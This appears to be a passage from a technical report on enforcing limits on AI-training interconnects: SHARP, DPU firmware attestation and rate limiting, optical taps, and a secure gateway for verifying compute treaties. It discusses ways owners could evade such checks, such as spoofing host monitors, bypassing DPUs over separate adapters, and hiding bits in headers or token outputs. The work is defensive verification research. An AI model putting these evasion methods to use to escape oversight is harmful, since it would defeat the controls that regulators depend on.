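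Neither study tested SHARP on thousands of accelerators, which is the scale that matters most for a rule on frontier training. At that scale, delays could make a refusal hurt a job more than the calculation based on volume predicts. But a developer could respond by running the job for longer, adding network links or using a software tree, which NCCL also offers. In Yuan and colleagues' design, a group that can't get a whole tree routinely releases what it has and falls back on software such as NCCL. To prevent a large run, a rule would have to block or slow the packets themselves.

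### How many clusters use it

Figures on SHARP's use in large training runs are hard to find. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, says that many training clusters have deployed it, but this doesn't show how many jobs use it. *In-Network Collective Operations* (2026) reports that the difficulty of building trees held back early adoption of such systems. Trees are hard to build because jobs start and stop on changing sets of servers and each switch can support only a limited number of trees. Both problems get worse when several tenants share a cluster.

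SHARP's reach also depends on InfiniBand's market share. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that, in the Blackwell GPU generation, NVIDIA has shipped far more Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment than Quantum InfiniBand equipment. A rule based on SHARP would miss clusters that use Ethernet for their scale-out network.

### The same function on Ethernet

*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) showed that Ethernet switches could add up gradients. Its system, SwitchML, used programmable switches and needed its own way to recover lost packets, because standard Ethernet doesn't guarantee delivery as InfiniBand does.

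Commercial chips now offer the function too. Broadcom (2025) announced in July 2025 that it was shipping Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip that performs all-reduce and two related operations and works with any vendor's accelerators. But Broadcom aims it mainly at scale-up networks and scientific computing. Its larger Tomahawk 6, which was shipping in production volume by March 2026 (Broadcom, 2026), is meant for scale-out networks as well. In the 2026 announcement, Broadcom promotes that chip's load balancing and congestion management but doesn't mention adding up gradients.

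An open standard for the scale-out network is at an earlier stage. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, listed the function among its areas of work in its *Ultra Ethernet Specification Update*, published before version 1.0 of its standard. The group's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) cover only corrections and clarifications.

Yuan and colleagues, from a different industry group, attribute the slow progress to the number of companies involved. One company may make the switches, another the adapters and a third the communication software, and none gains much by moving first. Their design works with standard adapters but needs switches with enough arithmetic hardware. On one Huawei switch, it handled large messages at only about 11 Gbit/s, compared with about 72 Gbit/s when they removed the addition step.

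Their design also has a central manager that maps the network, builds a tree for each group of processes and assigns switch memory to it. If Ethernet operators adopt the design, this manager would give an enforcer job records similar to those from SHARP's aggregation manager. As with SHARP, the records would omit jobs that never request a tree.

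## The case for the server adapter: how a DPU applies rules at each machine

A training job needs an adapter to send a gradient to another server, whereas it can avoid SHARP. If the adapter is a DPU, it can discard a forbidden packet before it leaves the server. The rule then doesn't depend on the switches, so it could also cover Ethernet clusters, which have no subnet manager. A DPU can also sign a statement of which firmware it is running, which a verifier can check remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for compliance hardware attached to AI chips, discusses repurposing the adapter for this kind of work.

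A monitoring program on the host is cheaper than a DPU but easier to tamper with, which explains much of the DPU's appeal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested interconnect limits with such a program on two servers with two GPUs each. The program read each server's network counters and sent the readings to a central database. They call it trivially spoofable because it runs on the prover's own hardware, where the prover could alter the results. The database received a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheating prover could also time its transfers to avoid the speed alarm, at least until a second alarm on the hourly total went off.

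A DPU would take the meter out of the host's reach and act on every packet. But the prover still owns the DPU, so the verifier needs a way to check what it is running.

### Checking the card's firmware

NVIDIA lists a hardware root of trust, secure boot and attestation among the features of BlueField-4, its newest DPU. A hardware root of trust is a key and a small program that the manufacturer builds into the chip, where later software can't change them. Devices with these features generally work as follows:

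1. When the card powers up, the built-in program checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware. If the signature is wrong, the card doesn't start.
2. Each piece of firmware checks the next in the same way, up to the card's operating system.
3. Along the way, the card records a hash of each piece. Changing a single byte of the firmware would change its hash.
4. The verifier sends the card a random number. The card signs the number together with the hashes, using a private key that stays inside the chip.
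5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

The first two steps are secure boot, and the rest are attestation. The random number stops the owner from recording a good answer and replaying it after changing the firmware. BlueField-4 follows SPDM, an industry standard for such exchanges, so a verifier wouldn't have to invent its own protocol.

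Secure boot may accept an old version of the firmware that has a valid signature but a known security flaw. With attestation, the verifier can recognise the old version by its hash and require an update.

However, genuine firmware can run with any rules the operator loads, or with none, so a DPU with an empty rule table could pass attestation and still let every packet through. The verifier would therefore want either a hash of the rules in the card's signed statement or firmware with the rules built in. NVIDIA's datasheet names the attestation standard but doesn't list what the signed statement covers. Attestation also can't show that the server's traffic passes through the card, and relying on it means trusting whoever holds the signing keys.

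### Shutting out the host

The separation between a DPU and its host depends on how the operator sets up the card. In a white paper on one of its GPU servers, Cisco (2026) lists BlueField-3 cards among the components whose firmware an operator updates from the host's operating system. NVIDIA documents both a "host trusted" arrangement and a stricter one it calls zero trust.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes how to set up the stricter version. The DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host has no access to the software that manages the DPU. Administrators instead reach the DPU through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on its own network. Someone with full control of the host can still send packets, but can't use that control to change the rules the DPU applies to them.

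The guide's demonstration has two servers, each with a BlueField-3 DPU as its only connection for workload traffic. All of this traffic passes through a routing service on the DPU. An enforcer would want the same arrangement, because a host with a second network card could use it to bypass the DPU.

The guide also explains how to install Argus, an NVIDIA service that inspects the host's memory from the DPU without running software on the host. According to NVIDIA, Argus can list new processes, hash the programs they run and record how many bytes each suspicious connection transfers. NVIDIA sells it for detecting intruders, but an enforcer might use the same information to check whether a server is running an approved inference program. That would be far more intrusive than counting packets, and a company protecting trade secrets would probably resist it.

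### Filtering, limiting and counting

A DPU sorts packets into flows, which are series of packets with the same source, destination and protocol. Its processors typically examine the start of a flow, determine how to treat it and write the result into a table in the card's network hardware. The hardware then handles the remaining packets without the processors. Gradient traffic needs this shortcut because the processors would struggle to examine every packet at 400 Gbit/s.

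If every scale-out adapter were a DPU under the earlier licence for two groups of 512 accelerators, each card in group A would hold a list of group A's addresses and discard packets for any other destination. Packets for group B would never leave the server. If the owner had altered a card in A, the cards in B could still discard its packets, as long as they could identify the sender. Addresses are easy to forge, so the cards would need a stronger check, such as encryption with keys that only members of the same group hold. BlueField-4 has hardware for encrypting traffic.

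The InfiniBand leaf switches already keep A and B apart with partition keys. A DPU can apply finer rules, such as allowing one service on a machine and blocking another. BlueField-4 can also track connections, so it could let a server answer requests from users but not open connections to other servers.

Applying the same rule on both Ethernet and InfiniBand may take extra work. BlueField-4 supports both networks, as does BlueField-3, according to NVIDIA's manual. But the zero-trust guide uses Ethernet switches and internet-style routing, and the tunnelling features in the BlueField-4 datasheet are also for Ethernet and internet traffic. On InfiniBand, an enforcer might still need the subnet manager's partition keys or new software for the DPU.

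A DPU can also slow a flow down instead of blocking it. *NVIDIA BlueField DPU*, a set of unofficial notes, lists rate limiting among the card's functions. Network devices commonly limit rates with an allowance that refills at the permitted speed. Each packet uses part of the allowance, and when none is left, the device delays or drops further packets.

Suppose the limit is 1 MB/s, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for their own small cluster, and unused allowance can build up for 60 seconds. A server could send a burst of 60 MB after a quiet minute but couldn't average more than 1 MB/s for long. The gradients of a model with 671 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, come to about 1.34 TB. Sending them once at 1 MB/s would take more than 15 days.

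The third function, counting, needs very little from the card. A server with eight GPUs that each generate 10,000 tokens a second, at 2 bytes per token, sends about 14 GB a day. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a ring, each server sends about 280 GB in every 25.6-second step, or roughly 945 TB a day. A verifier could tell these two servers apart by reading one counter once a day, as long as the gradients pass through the card that counts.

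### The DPU usually isn't in the gradients' path

The gradients usually leave through adapters other than the DPU. NVIDIA's slide deck *NVLink Fusion* (2025) shows the board layout for the company's rack-scale systems, in which the DPU on each board connects to the "north-south" (front-end) network and separate ConnectX-8 adapters connect to the "east-west" (scale-out) network.

NVIDIA has kept this division in its latest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Each compute tray, a server with four GPUs, has an 800 Gbit/s BlueField-4 DPU and 1.6 Tbit/s of ConnectX-9 SuperNIC bandwidth per GPU. The SuperNICs in a tray therefore total 6.4 Tbit/s, eight times the DPU's bandwidth. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes a similar division, in which the Salina DPU handles network security and storage while the Vulcano adapter serves the scale-out network.

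This is a serious problem for the endpoint case, because a forbidden training run could use the SuperNICs even if all the protections described so far worked on the DPU beside them. An operator could also use DPUs for the scale-out network, since BlueField-3 matches the 400 Gbit/s of a typical H100 adapter. But a server would then need eight DPUs for that network, and their extra processors do little to speed up training, so few owners would do this unless a rule required it.

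#### How far ASTRA closes the gap

BlueField-4 introduces a feature that could help, the Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture (ASTRA). NVIDIA says it extends security and management to ConnectX-9 SuperNICs in "select" Rubin platforms. It is intended for cloud companies that rent out whole servers.

In ASTRA, the DPU probably manages the SuperNICs' settings, and the SuperNICs apply them to the packets. The gradients probably don't go through the DPU, because an 800 Gbit/s card can't carry 6.4 Tbit/s of traffic. Managing the settings could be enough to enforce a rule that keeps two groups apart, since the DPU would only have to give each SuperNIC the right settings and stop the host from changing them.

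A cap on data flow or a traffic record would require more. The datasheet doesn't specify which SuperNIC settings the DPU controls, or whether it can limit individual flows on the SuperNICs or collect the SuperNICs' counters. Nor does it specify whether one signed statement can cover both the DPU and the SuperNICs. An enforcer would need these details before relying on ASTRA. Even if the answers were good, ASTRA wouldn't cover the many H100 and Blackwell servers that companies already run.

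### A limit for servers that only do inference

A DPU on the front-end network is well placed to enforce an interconnect limit. The owner could disconnect the scale-out network, leaving the DPU as each server's only link to other machines. Gradients sent between servers would then have to pass through the DPU.

Disconnecting the scale-out network wouldn't be enough without a limit on the DPU. A 400 Gbit/s front-end link has an eighth of the bandwidth of eight scale-out links at the same speed, so a patient owner could still train over it. With a limit, the rules on each DPU might look like this:

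| Traffic | Into the server | Out of the server |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests and answers, through a gateway | Low limit | Low limit |
| Files from an approved store of models | High limit | Very low limit |
| Other inference servers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Management | Low limit | Low limit |

The model store has separate rules because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin found, loading a model onto a server briefly produces far more traffic than serving it does. At 1 MB/s, a 671-billion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter would take almost eight days to load. They suggest first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. A DPU could allow fast transfers only from that server, and the very low limit on traffic back to it would keep the owner from using the store to pass gradients between machines.

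This design suits rack-scale systems best. In an NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs can share one copy of a model over NVLink, so serving the model needs little traffic outside the rack. The same limit would hamper a company much more if it split a large model across several eight-GPU servers, because the servers have to exchange partial results for every token.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the compute-verification company Lucid Computing, proposes limiting a 72-GPU rack to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. The design puts the limiter where the rack connects to the outside network. If an enforcer instead divided the allowance equally among the DPUs in the rack's 18 trays, each DPU would have to hold its tray to about 56 Mbit/s. Lucid Computing hasn't yet built the design or tested it against attacks.

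#### Amodo's prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering firm, prototyped a limiter of roughly this kind in 2026, using DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays. They treat its success as further evidence that interconnect limits can work. Their report doesn't describe Amodo's hardware, the speeds it tried or its measurements, and doesn't mention any attempt to defeat the limiter. The prototype is therefore evidence that a DPU can limit a tray's traffic, but little evidence that it would work against an owner trying to evade it.

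Amodo Design tested a DPU on a harder task in *Network Traffic Hashing*: whether a BlueField-3 could hash every packet on a 400 Gbit/s link. A verifier could later use these hashes to confirm that the data the owner hands over matches what crossed the link. Amodo planned to attach the card to a network tap, so it wouldn't have had to handle a server's ordinary traffic as well.

The card was too slow in both of Amodo's tests. None of the hash functions reached 400 Gbit/s on its 16 processor cores. Its encryption hardware reached at most about 162 Gbit/s at any packet size, because every packet had to travel from the card's memory to that hardware and back. NVIDIA advertises encryption at 400 Gbit/s, but in that mode the card checks packets as they pass and doesn't make the hashes available to software. Amodo concluded that the DPU wasn't viable for this job.

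Amodo thought that a DPU with 32 to 64 cores might be able to hash traffic at 400 Gbit/s. BlueField-4 has 64 newer cores, but its link runs at 800 Gbit/s, and Amodo didn't test it. Limiting or counting traffic is much easier than hashing it because the card only needs each packet's header and length. A DPU could therefore be good at enforcing a limit even if it is poor at recording what the traffic contained.

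### Why Cisco is moving its firewall into the server

The best commercial evidence for enforcing rules at the server comes from Cisco, which sells switches and would presumably like to keep enforcement in them. Its "smart switches" already contain a firewall, but according to Tech Field Day's summary of a talk by Cisco's Javed Asghar, they suit front-end networks of lower-capacity systems and run into strict performance limits with the 400 and 800 Gbit/s traffic of newer ones. Cisco is therefore putting its Hypershield firewall on BlueField DPUs inside the servers.

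A switch that joins 32 servers at 800 Gbit/s each may have to handle 25.6 Tbit/s, while each server's DPU has to handle at most 800 Gbit/s. Adding a server also adds a DPU, so the firewall's capacity grows with the cluster.

This is still a vendor's claim about its own product, and Cisco's announcement gives no performance measurements. The claim concerns security on the front-end network, where the announcement says the firewall protects "front-end fabric servers". It also doesn't extend to every check a switch can make, because a firewall that remembers each connection does far more work per packet than an InfiniBand switch that checks a partition key. Cisco's experience is a reason to put complicated rules in the server, but simple ones can stay in the switch.

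Cisco's version has two features that an enforcer might adopt. Operators can first run it in a monitoring mode to see which programs communicate with each other, and start blocking traffic only once they understand the normal pattern. Such a trial period could reveal legitimate jobs that a new rule on AI compute would break. The firewall can also export metadata, such as source and destination, for every packet instead of just a sample.

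Those records could become unwieldy. A full 400 Gbit/s link carrying packets of about 4,000 bytes handles around 12 million packets a second. If each record takes 50 bytes, which is a guess, each server would produce about 600 MB of records a second. The flow counters would be better for a rule that needs only totals.

Asghar also said that adapting the firewall to each kind of hardware adds 20% to 40% to the development work, and that releases for Cisco's AMD-based switches and for NVIDIA's DPUs come one to three months apart. A regulator that wanted one rule on every vendor's cards should expect similar delays, including for urgent security fixes.

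### One compromised card

The main objection to enforcing rules at the server is that every server needs a working card that nobody has tampered with. A card that breaks down is the lesser problem, because if the DPU is the server's only connection, the server goes offline and the rule still holds. A card that the owner has altered is worse, because it keeps the server connected without applying the rule.

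One server that isn't following the rules can't train a large model by itself. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed performs about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, it would need about 100 years to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Finishing in a month would take around 1,200 such servers.

Memory is another obstacle. Lucid Computing considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate for current frontier models. Training it would require at least 480 TB of fast memory for the model and related data. A 72-GPU rack has 13.5 TB, so the owner would need about 36 racks to hold one copy. Lucid Computing generated the analysis behind these figures with a Claude model, but the shortage is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

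Compromising one server's card also doesn't remove the limit on its connections to other servers. Traffic between two servers passes through a DPU at each end, so the connection stays slow if either DPU still applies the limit. The owner gets fast connections only among servers whose cards it has altered. To train on 1,200 servers, it would have to alter the cards in all 1,200, and a verifier that inspected even a small random sample would probably find an altered card.

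This reply works only for large runs. A single server can fine-tune an existing model or train a small one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that interconnect limits don't prevent training that fits inside the limited group.

It also assumes that the owner has to compromise the cards one by one. NVIDIA's zero-trust guide tells operators to set the same administrator password on every DPU's management controller and to manage them all from one system. This setup is convenient for a cloud company and protects the cards from customers who control only a host. But an owner with that password could change the rules on 1,200 servers almost as easily as on one.

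## The case for trusting neither: independent taps on the links

An owner that controls its DPUs probably controls its subnet manager too. Some researchers would therefore leave both to the owner and instead collect evidence with network taps, which copy the traffic on a link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe taps as similar to interconnect limits but more involved.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the broadest argument for this approach. It assumes the hardest case, in which the owner is a state acting together with all its companies and the verifier is a rival state that wants to steal the owner's models.

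### Why rivals can't simply share a chip

Cankaya considers it close to impossible to make a DPU or switch chip trustworthy by having experts from both states inspect it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

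DPU attestation doesn't solve this, because it relies on the manufacturer's keys and supply chain. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist a foreign government, let alone its own. This objection may be stronger for one side. An American verifier might accept NVIDIA's signature on a card in a Chinese data centre, while the Chinese owner might worry about what else the card was doing.

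Cankaya proposes that each state use processors it made or chose itself, and that both states inspect only the parts that contain no logic.

### Splitting the light

The most important of these parts is the optical splitter. Longer cables in a data centre are optical fibres, which carry data as light. In the simplest splitter, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, so some of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter needs no power or software. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

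A 90/10 splitter sends 90% of the light to its destination and 10% to the tap. Engineers measure the loss in decibels:

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 dB

This loss is small, but fast links can tolerate little loss of light. Corning, which makes tap modules, warns that other connectors use up the margin too, at 0.25 to 0.6 dB each in its examples. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that single-mode fibre, the usual choice for longer links, can generally tolerate a splitter, while multimode fibre, which is common on shorter links, mostly can't. Citing measurements from Meta's data centres, Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause noticeably more link failures across a large fleet.

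### What the verifier receives

The tap sends the verifier only a hash of each group of packets, and the owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must then supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which hashes it again, repeats the declared computation and reports whether the results agree.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

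1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an owner that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks doesn't grow with the cluster, which keeps the audits affordable.

The owner needs protection too, since the verifier's device sees all the traffic on the link. Cankaya proposes the following arrangement:

1. A splitter on the tap's output gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends.
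2. The owner hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results. If the tap sends anything extra, the two won't match.
3. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. The owner therefore runs a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times.
4. A second splitter, after the relay, lets the verifier confirm that the owner hasn't changed the hashes.

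Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but the hashing has to keep up with the link. Amodo Design's tests ruled out the BlueField-3 for this job, but the company found that an ordinary 32-core server could hash nearly 400 Gbit/s of traffic when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long. The server fell behind on short packets.

However, the two functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets, AES-GMAC and SipHash, both use a secret key. The owner would need that key to recompute the hashes, but anyone with an AES-GMAC key can construct two different messages with the same hash. The verifier would therefore have to withhold each key until the traffic had passed, which would delay the owner's check. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

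Amodo also doubts that a verifier could put a server on each of 10,000 or more links. It expects some schemes to need FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, but hasn't tested one. Cankaya estimates from published designs that a mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash the traffic on a 400 Gbit/s link using less than a quarter of the chip's capacity.

### What the taps would cost

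The cost depends on where the verifier draws the boundary. For inference, it could enclose a group of a few hundred accelerators and tap only the links that leave the group. Training sends gradients between many such groups, so the boundary would have to surround the whole training cluster, or the verifier would also need taps on the scale-out and storage networks. Cankaya gives these estimates as shares of the data centre's total cost:

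| Links | Traffic captured | Upfront cost |
|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | All | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | All, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

The figures cover only parts, not the guards and inspections that stop an owner from running a cable around a tap. For storage, Cankaya's appendix gives a higher range of 0.6% to 0.75%, although the parts it lists add up to roughly the range in the table.

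The estimate for outside links starts with 256 H100-generation GPUs serving a chatbot at speeds published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They produce about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 250 bytes with its formatting:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gbit/s

A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would therefore send out about 600 Gbit/s. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses these links, so the estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. The verifier would then need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (the parts that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion.

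Inside the data centre, the same 256 GPUs can exchange about 205 Tbit/s with other groups, counting both directions, which is too much for anyone to store. Cankaya would put a splitter on each of the 256 links and use an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to an FPGA. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic leaves about 20 Gbit/s to process. The parts cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the group's $12 million price. Tapping links closer to the servers can cost more because the owner may have to replace multimode transceivers first.

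A sample this small can still be useful. A piece of a gradient is a long list of numbers that no other computation is likely to produce, so the verifier can repeat part of the declared training run and look for the same list. The owner would have to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, or the search would take too long.

Supply may be a harder limit than price. The world has the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At one optical switch per 256 H100s, a global treaty would need about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast that annual production will pass 50,000 by 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with the outside links, adding storage within about a year and leaving the links between accelerators until later.

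### Copper and the modified switch

Inside a rack, accelerators usually communicate over short copper cables, which are cheaper than fibre. A passive part can't split the electrical signals on these cables. A tap has to convert them into bits and then send them on again, without delaying the accelerators too much. Cankaya considers two ways to do this:

- **A modified switch chip:** a chip such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch already holds the traffic as bits. Its maker could add an interface that copies a sample of them for the verifier, with no delay to the original traffic. This would require a new version of the chip, and only the maker could produce it.
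- **A modified retimer:** a retimer is a chip that cleans up a signal partway along a cable and sends it on. Its maker could also add an interface for the verifier, but each retimer would delay the traffic by 60 nanoseconds or more.

Cankaya expects either option to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Modifying the switch would make it a monitoring point again, this time in the scale-up network. But the verifier would again rely on one company's complex chip to copy the traffic faithfully. Cankaya leaves open whether either option can be made trustworthy.

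The gap will matter more as racks grow. NVIDIA's planned NVL576 rack has about 150 TB of fast memory. Training a current frontier model would need about 48 TB, by Lucid Computing's figures. Cankaya says one NVL576 rack could train such a model, but doesn't calculate how long this would take.

Google's pods pose a similar problem on a larger scale. One pod can join more than 9,000 of Google's own AI chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside it without crossing a tap between pods. Many of the links inside a pod are optical, but each fibre carries data in both directions at the same wavelength, which makes splitters hard to use.

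### A gateway for everything that leaves

A verifier that can't see inside a rack can still try to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for this purpose, which would sit on the links between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world. Unlike a passive tap, it would intercept each packet and rewrite part of it before sending it on.

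Rewriting is necessary because an owner can hide messages in details that don't affect the content. For example, a computer opening a connection can choose its own port number, so choosing 5000 or 5001 can signal one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry about 10 MB a day.

The gateway would remove such messages in four steps:

1. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result.
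2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite header fields that the sender could choose freely. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.
4. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier, with splitters and a relay like those on the taps.

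The verifier could guess the contents if each hash covered too little text. With one token per hash and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier could hash every possible message. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

The researchers haven't built the gateway. Their software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gbit/s link. Other teams have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 Gbit/s, but those designs assume that everyone trusts whoever runs the device. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

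The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. When the verifier repeats a computation, small rounding differences can change the output, so it has to tolerate some mismatches. Drawing on other researchers' results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 Mbit/s

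At that rate, the owner could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days or send out the results of secret inference. A compactly coded token takes 16 to 32 bits, so the owner could hide one secret token in every 160 to 320 public ones. These figures assume the worst case, in which the cluster is fully busy and the owner controls every answer. Exact replay would remove most of this hidden capacity, and the researchers cite recent work suggesting that it is achievable, but the gateway can't do the replay alone.

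The owner would also have to store the data that the gateway hashes. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper bound at 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. This is under 1% of the data centre's cost, but far more than the taps would cost. Compression and less wasteful formatting could greatly reduce the storage needed.

### Guards, keys and false alarms

A passive tap can't stop a packet. If the audits come too late, a forbidden training run may finish before anyone notices it. The gateway can hold back traffic at the edge of the data centre, but it has no effect on gradients travelling between servers inside.

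The taps also work only in a guarded building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling and everyone who enters, with sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. An owner might also send data through the power lines. Cankaya would try to keep such hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, because eliminating them is much harder.

Encrypted links require further arrangements. If the server's operator holds the keys, it can save them and give them to the audit facility after use. But some chips have secure enclaves that hide the keys even from the operator. In that case, Cankaya says, the owner would have to leave the tapped links unencrypted, or the verifier would need a more complicated tap that decrypts the traffic. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that most frontier AI computing still used unencrypted internal networks, but NVIDIA is moving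 towards encrypting them.

Finally, a hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. The two states would need to agree in advance how to investigate, because a cheat could otherwise blame every mismatch on a fault. But too many false alarms could bring down the treaty.

### Which owners justify the trouble

All this is excessive for a cooperative owner. A cloud company that wants to show what its customers did can use logs from its switches or DPUs. Stock exchanges already use taps to record what traders do. Deutsche Börse has installed 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, and Cankaya cites them as a precedent. But the exchange is watching traders on a network it runs, which is much easier than watching the network's owner.

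A company suspected of cheating its own government is an intermediate case. The regulator can demand records, send inspectors and impose fines, and it may trust a domestic vendor's chips. Taps on the outside links might still be worth having because the parts are cheap.

The full system makes the most sense when the cluster's owner is a rival state that wants to cheat without being caught. That state has the skill to alter a DPU or a switch, and a single failed audit could expose its cheating. An openly defiant state could expel the guards and disconnect the taps. The verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, but the state would still have a working cluster.

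## How many devices must be governed, and which networks have a central manager

Amodo's doubt about putting a server on each of 10,000 links suggests a practical advantage of switches. One switch serves many accelerators, so an enforcer that relied on switches would have fewer devices to register, update and inspect than one that relied on adapters. How many fewer depends on how the operator builds the network. In an InfiniBand cluster, the enforcer could also start with the subnet manager, which configures all the switches. But many of the largest clusters now use Ethernet and don't have a subnet manager.

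### Counting switches and adapters

Suppose every switch has k ports and the network has no oversubscription, meaning that each leaf has as much capacity towards the spines as towards the servers. Half of each leaf's ports connect to servers, and the other half connect to k/2 spines. A spine can join up to k leaves, one per port, so the largest two-tier network has k leaves and k/2 spines. To connect more servers, the operator builds k blocks, each with k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches, and joins them with k²/4 switches in a third tier.

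- **Two tiers:** k²/2 server ports and 3k/2 switches
- **Three tiers:** k³/4 server ports and 5k²/4 switches

Each switch therefore accounts for k/3 server ports in a full two-tier network, but only k/5 in a three-tier one.

NVIDIA's largest Quantum-3 InfiniBand switches have 144 ports. Two tiers of them can serve 10,368 accelerators with 216 switches, or one for every 48 accelerators. With one adapter per accelerator, the same cluster has 10,368 adapters. Three tiers of 64-port switches can serve 65,536 accelerators but need 5,120 switches, or one for about every 13 accelerators.

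The device counts are closer if the enforcer uses DPUs. With one DPU per eight-accelerator server, the smaller cluster has 1,296 DPUs, or six per switch, and the larger has 8,192, or 1.6 per switch. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks have one DPU for every four GPUs, which would double these numbers.

But DPUs usually don't carry the gradients, so a rule on training traffic would probably have to cover the scale-out adapters. Some of these adapters now have functions useful for enforcement. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) lists rate limits, traffic meters that can drop packets, secure boot and attestation among the features of an 800 Gbit/s Broadcom adapter. The adapter's management tools run on the server's own Linux system, though, so a host administrator can probably change the limits.

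#### Governing only the leaves

Every packet between two servers on the scale-out network crosses a leaf switch, so an enforcer could ignore the higher tiers. This would reduce the number of switches to govern from 216 to 144 in the smaller cluster and from 5,120 to 2,048 in the larger one. The reduction is greatest in three-tier networks, where most switches only connect other switches.

#### Several networks side by side

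OpenAI and Microsoft avoid the third tier by splitting each adapter's connection. Araujo, Chow and colleagues explain in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) that a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s can instead run 512 ports at 100 Gbit/s. Each 800 Gbit/s adapter then has eight 100 Gbit/s ports, and each port joins a separate two-tier network called a plane.

With k = 512, one plane serves 131,072 adapters with 768 switches. Eight planes need 6,144 switches, which is three-fifths as many per accelerator as a three-tier network would need.

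| Network | Accelerators | Leaves | All switches | DPUs, one per eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, 144 ports | 10,368 | 144 | 216 | 1,296 |
| Three tiers, 64 ports | 65,536 | 2,048 | 5,120 | 8,192 |
| Two tiers in eight planes, 64 ports split into 512 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 16,384 |

Splitting the connections doesn't change the number of leaves per accelerator, but every adapter now connects to eight leaves, and the enforcer has to govern them all. If it missed one plane, each accelerator would still have a 100 Gbit/s connection that the rule didn't cover, or 100 GB a second for a server with eight accelerators. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a ring all-reduce over the ungoverned plane would take 2.8 seconds instead of 0.35. The owner could easily tolerate that delay if each step involves 20 seconds of computing.

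Each separate InfiniBand subnet needs its own running subnet manager, so a verifier would have to read eight configurations for a cluster with eight subnets.

#### What a smaller number is worth

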